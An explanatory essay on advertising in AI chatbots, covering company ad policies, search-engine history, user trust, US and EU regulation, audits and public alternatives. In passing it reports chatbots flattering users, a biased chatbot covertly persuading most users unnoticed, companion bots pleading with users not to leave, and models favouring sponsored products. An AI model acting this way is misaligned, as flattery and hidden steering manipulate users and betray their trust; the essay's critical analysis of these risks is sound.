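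The point about unpredictable effects has good support, since ChatGPT became far more flattering than OpenAI intended after the company added users' ratings to its training in 2025. Anthropic's point about engagement is weaker. Anthropic objects that even ads kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to increase how long and how often people use a chatbot. But subscriptions also give a company a reason to bring users back, and Cheng and colleagues found that Claude, which has no ads, still endorsed users' actions more often than people did.

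Anthropic's promise rules out influence that advertisers pay for, such as a paid line in the system prompt or a paid change to search rankings. It can't stop outsiders from planting promotional pages on the web for Claude to find. It also concerns Anthropic's own service, so a bookshop that builds an assistant on Claude could probably still tell it to push sponsored books. Anthropic also wants Claude to make purchases and bookings when users ask. The post doesn't rule out commissions on those purchases, which would give Anthropic a financial stake in what people buy.

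Anthropic earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gives up fairly little by refusing ads and gains a selling point. MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) describes a Super Bowl commercial that mocked ChatGPT's ads, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* quotes the slogan, "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The company could still change its policy, and it promises only to be open about its reasons if it revisits the decision.

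Perplexity started showing ads in 2024 and began phasing them out in late 2025. According to MacRumors' *Perplexity Abandons AI Advertising Strategy Over Trust Worries* (2026), an executive told the *Financial Times* that people will keep using and paying for Perplexity only if they trust it to give "the best possible answer". But trust may not have been the only reason, because EMARKETER reports that Perplexity had struggled to make money from AI search and now earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. Executives said they had no plans to return to ads, but TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) calls the halt temporary.

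OpenAI argues that ads pay for wide access. It says the Free and Go plans need a lot of infrastructure, and that ads can help support them without changing how ChatGPT works. This argument suits OpenAI, but it has some force because only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. Anthropic also offers a free plan, but far fewer people use Claude.

### Will early promises last?

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing ads. In a *New York Times* essay, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, Hitzig accepts that ads can be an important source of revenue and predicts that the first ones will probably follow OpenAI's principles. Hitzig worries that later ones won't, because a growing advertising business gives OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules.

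Hitzig's main precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later ended the votes, and the FTC found that changes it had marketed as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames an advertising model that rewarded engagement. This history supports the warning that promises can weaken over time, but one company's record isn't enough to separate the effects of advertising from those of other pressures to grow.

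Ten months after the essay, the evidence on OpenAI is mixed. The company has allowed ads beside more kinds of conversation, as it had said it might, and has added Sponsored Agents. But the ads are still labelled and separate from the answers.

Hitzig thinks there are alternatives to either running ads or limiting the product to the rich. One is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work people once did, which would pay for everyone else's access. Similarly, American telecom carriers already contribute to a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households.

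Replacing ChatGPT's ad revenue looks manageable at present. The ads bring in at most about $3 billion a year, and businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue of roughly $50 billion. A surcharge of 12 percent or less on those businesses would cover the loss if no customers left. Some probably would leave for a cheaper rival unless the law imposed the same surcharge on every AI company. Replacing the $30 billion in ad revenue that some commentators expect by 2030 would be much harder.

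Hitzig's second proposal is to keep the ads but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over them. German law already gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards. Hitzig's board would decide which conversations OpenAI could use for targeting, what counted as an important policy change, and what users had to be told. To protect the answers themselves, it would also need a say in the reward signals OpenAI trains on and the versions it releases.

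A third option is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative that must act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may use their records. A similar arrangement could make a big difference at Meta, which uses conversations to target ads elsewhere. It would do less to reduce flattery, because a company can learn that people like agreement without knowing who they are.

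### What happened to web search

Google has sold ads next to search results since 2000, so its history is a useful test of whether ads and results stay separate. In 1998 its founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote, based partly on the history of other media, that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, the top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

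Google's ad labels became less prominent. It originally put ads on a shaded background. In 2013 the FTC warned search companies that people were finding it harder to tell ads from other results. By 2014 Google had replaced the shading with a small yellow "Ad" label. In January 2020 it redesigned its desktop results so that ads and unpaid links looked very similar, then partly reversed the change after complaints. It now uses the clearer word "Sponsored". Public pressure can therefore reverse this kind of change, but only because everyone can see it.

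The best evidence about unpaid search results concerns companies favoring their own services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for giving its own shopping comparison service a prominent place while demoting rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. There is much weaker evidence that buying ads raises a company's unpaid ranking, which Google denies.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security) that low-quality content, ads and sites built to send shoppers to Amazon now dominate Google's results. They give no data, but a 2024 study by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues partly supports them. It tracked 7,392 product-review searches for a year and found that most results were pages that earned commissions on sales, although only a small share of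 the web's product reviews did. The problem also affected Bing and DuckDuckGo, and was caused by websites exploiting the rankings, not by payments to the search engines.

Brin and Page were right that commercial interests would affect search, but the clearest bias favoured Google rather than its advertisers. If chatbots follow the same path, companies may keep advertising from influencing the answers for decades while increasingly favouring their own products.

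### Would users notice and leave?

A Perplexity executive suggests that the fear of losing trust will keep companies honest, but hidden steering reduces trust in a company only if people notice it. In an Ipsos survey that EMARKETER cites, 63 percent of American adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, while less than a quarter said the opposite. They were answering a question about ads they could see.

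Most people may not notice when a chatbot steers them. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3 percent of participants noticed a bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. If one in ten of those people then left the service, the company would lose about 2.2 percent of the users it steered. At $2.50 a year in advertising revenue, the expected loss would be 5.5 cents per free user. If steering raised that revenue by 5 percent, it would bring in 12.5 cents per user, more than the expected loss. For a subscriber who pays $240 a year, the expected loss would be $5.28.

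Fear of losing trust protects subscribers much better than it protects the free users who see the ads. The 5 percent and the one in ten are invented, but the gap between the two kinds of user is so large that this conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

A public scandal could hurt a company far more than these individual departures. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery made OpenAI withdraw an update within days, and a leaked instruction to promote a sponsor might cause similar anger. The need to keep users' trust is therefore a fairly good safeguard against crude bias in the system prompt, but a poor one against a slow drift in training, because there would be no written instruction to leak.

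### What American law covers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC generally expects advertisers to disclose payments for endorsements if the audience would not assume they were paid for. If a tent's maker secretly paid for a chatbot's praise, that would probably already be illegal. Regulators could also act if OpenAI's promise of answer independence proved false. They would need evidence, and ordinary flattery would be much harder to treat as deception.

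Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the AI Advertising Disclosure Act in August 2026. According to *Magaziner Introduces Bill* (Office of Representative Seth Magaziner, 2026), the bill would require chatbot operators to disclose when an answer recommends or favourably mentions a product under a commercial arrangement. The disclosure would have to be visible without scrolling. The bill would also bar companies from instructing a chatbot to deny such arrangements when someone asks. The FTC, state attorneys general and harmed consumers could enforce the law.

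The bill would cover paid lines in a system prompt and paid changes to search rankings. Its ban on denials is useful because a suspicious user could ask. But labels have so far done little to stop promotion from working, and the disclosure rule has two gaps. The announcement warns that a chatbot may omit competitors, yet the rule it describes applies only to recommendations and favourable mentions, so it might not cover an answer that left out an advertiser's recall. It also might not cover a model that favoured advertisers because the company kept choosing versions that earned more, since no advertiser would have arranged this.

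Magaziner's announcement also cites an experiment in which models favoured sponsored flights, apparently the one by Wu and colleagues, but doesn't mention that the researchers had told the models to favour the sponsors.

Other bills deal with engagement, but only for minors. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026 (*Markey Introduces Legislation to Protect Children from Privacy and Safety Risks*). The bill would ban chatbot ads to minors and features that encourage them to use a chatbot more, such as push alerts. The ban on these features would probably change more than the ad ban, because OpenAI already doesn't show ads to users it identifies as under 18.

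A narrower bill from July would bar features "designed to foster" emotional dependence and compulsive use in minors, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). Some companion chatbots plead with users who say goodbye, but nobody has shown that companies designed them to. If a model learned to do this in training, its developer could argue that the bill didn't apply. A ban on anything that encourages use would be easier to enforce, but it could also cover features that make a chatbot more helpful.

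State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so companies may face different rules in different states.

### What European law covers

OpenAI will soon have to open ChatGPT to more scrutiny in the EU. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the "very large online search engines" that it supervises under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' wellbeing and fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

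Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish an archive of its ads. The archive would help researchers test whether ChatGPT favours advertisers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to record when each ad ran and who paid for it, while existing libraries of OpenAI’s ads give only rough start dates.

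It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They argue that even if it doesn't, the Act allows scrutiny of how OpenAI designs and uses the model, including its training data. For now, bias in how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources seems the easiest kind for regulators to address.

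Researchers can request data only to study the broad risks listed in the Act. These include harm to consumer protection, so a study of sponsored recommendations could qualify. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

EU consumer law also applies to smaller companies, such as those that make companion apps. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the current directive bans misleading claims, misleading omissions and aggressive practices by any trader that targets EU consumers. The ban on omissions could matter a lot for chatbots, because an answer can leave out a sponsor's product recall without containing anything false.

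In November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing that directive. Its Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover in some cases. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The rules would apply a year after the law came into force.

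A leaked draft had specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships and for AI shopping agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*. It also proposed banning constant pressure to change a decision. A companion that repeatedly begged someone not to log off might fit that description, although a single "You're leaving already?" probably wouldn't. Courts would also have to decide whether a chatbot's words are part of its interface.

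The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the published proposal's article on personalised advertising lacks one. The article restricts ads based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health records, so someone who tells a chatbot about money troubles may get little extra protection. Writing for a digital rights group in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it still leaves too much of the work to users.

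### Inspecting the system

Almost all these laws depend on somebody finding the bias. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems, a strict separation between the teams that improve ads and those that align the model, and a ban on paid influence over answers. Separate teams would make it harder for ad clicks to end up in the reward signals by accident, but the executives above both could still favour versions of the model that earned more.

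The centre also suggests building on a California law that requires disclosures for AI-generated content. That law seems a poor fit, because chatbot users need to know whether anybody paid to influence the answer, and they already know that a machine wrote it.

Outside auditors could use test accounts to compare answers about advertisers with answers about similar companies. With access to OpenAI's internal records, they could also look for the causes of any differences. They would need the system prompts for free and paid plans, the search ranking scores, the list of reward signals, and a record of why OpenAI released some versions and rejected others. None of this requires reading users' private conversations. The records of rejected versions would be especially valuable, because they could show whether the company ever turned down a version that would have brought more return visits or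 revenue because its answers were worse. One weakness of audits under the Digital Services Act is that the company pays the auditor.

Auditors can test models against published rules. Anthropic trains Claude using a published Constitution that makes genuine helpfulness a core principle. In 2025, OpenAI used its Model Spec to tell its models not to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These rules are sensible for a model, but they don't control how a company chooses between models.

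A stronger rule would bind the company. OpenAI could promise not to use ad clicks or purchases in training or when choosing between versions of ChatGPT, and to publish any differences between the instructions for free and paid plans. Giving up data on return visits would be harder, since they also help to show whether ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI could instead commit to rejecting any version that raised return visits but did worse on tests of flattery, and let auditors check that it kept this commitment.

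### A publicly run chatbot

Schneier and Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, want governments to build AI models and offer them to everyone under public oversight. Brin and Page similarly called in 1998 for a transparent search engine run by academics, because advertising created mixed incentives.

The developers of a public chatbot would have no advertisers or investors to please, so they would have no commercial motive to bias its instructions, rankings or training. But it might still flatter people just as much, because many of the same pressures would return if developers trained it on users' approval or ministers judged it by how many people used it. Websites could still manipulate the pages it retrieved.

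Dependence on government funding also carries risks. In Argentina, newspapers gave corruption scandals less space in months when they received more government advertising, and a government that funded a chatbot directly could have even more influence over it. A public chatbot would therefore need secure funding and managers whom ministers couldn't easily dismiss. It would also have to be good enough for people to choose it over ChatGPT, and building one that good would be expensive.

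Even a less popular public chatbot could help auditors if its developers published its training methods and system prompts. Auditors could ask it and ChatGPT the same questions each month and see whether ChatGPT's answers favoured its advertisers more as its advertising business grew.
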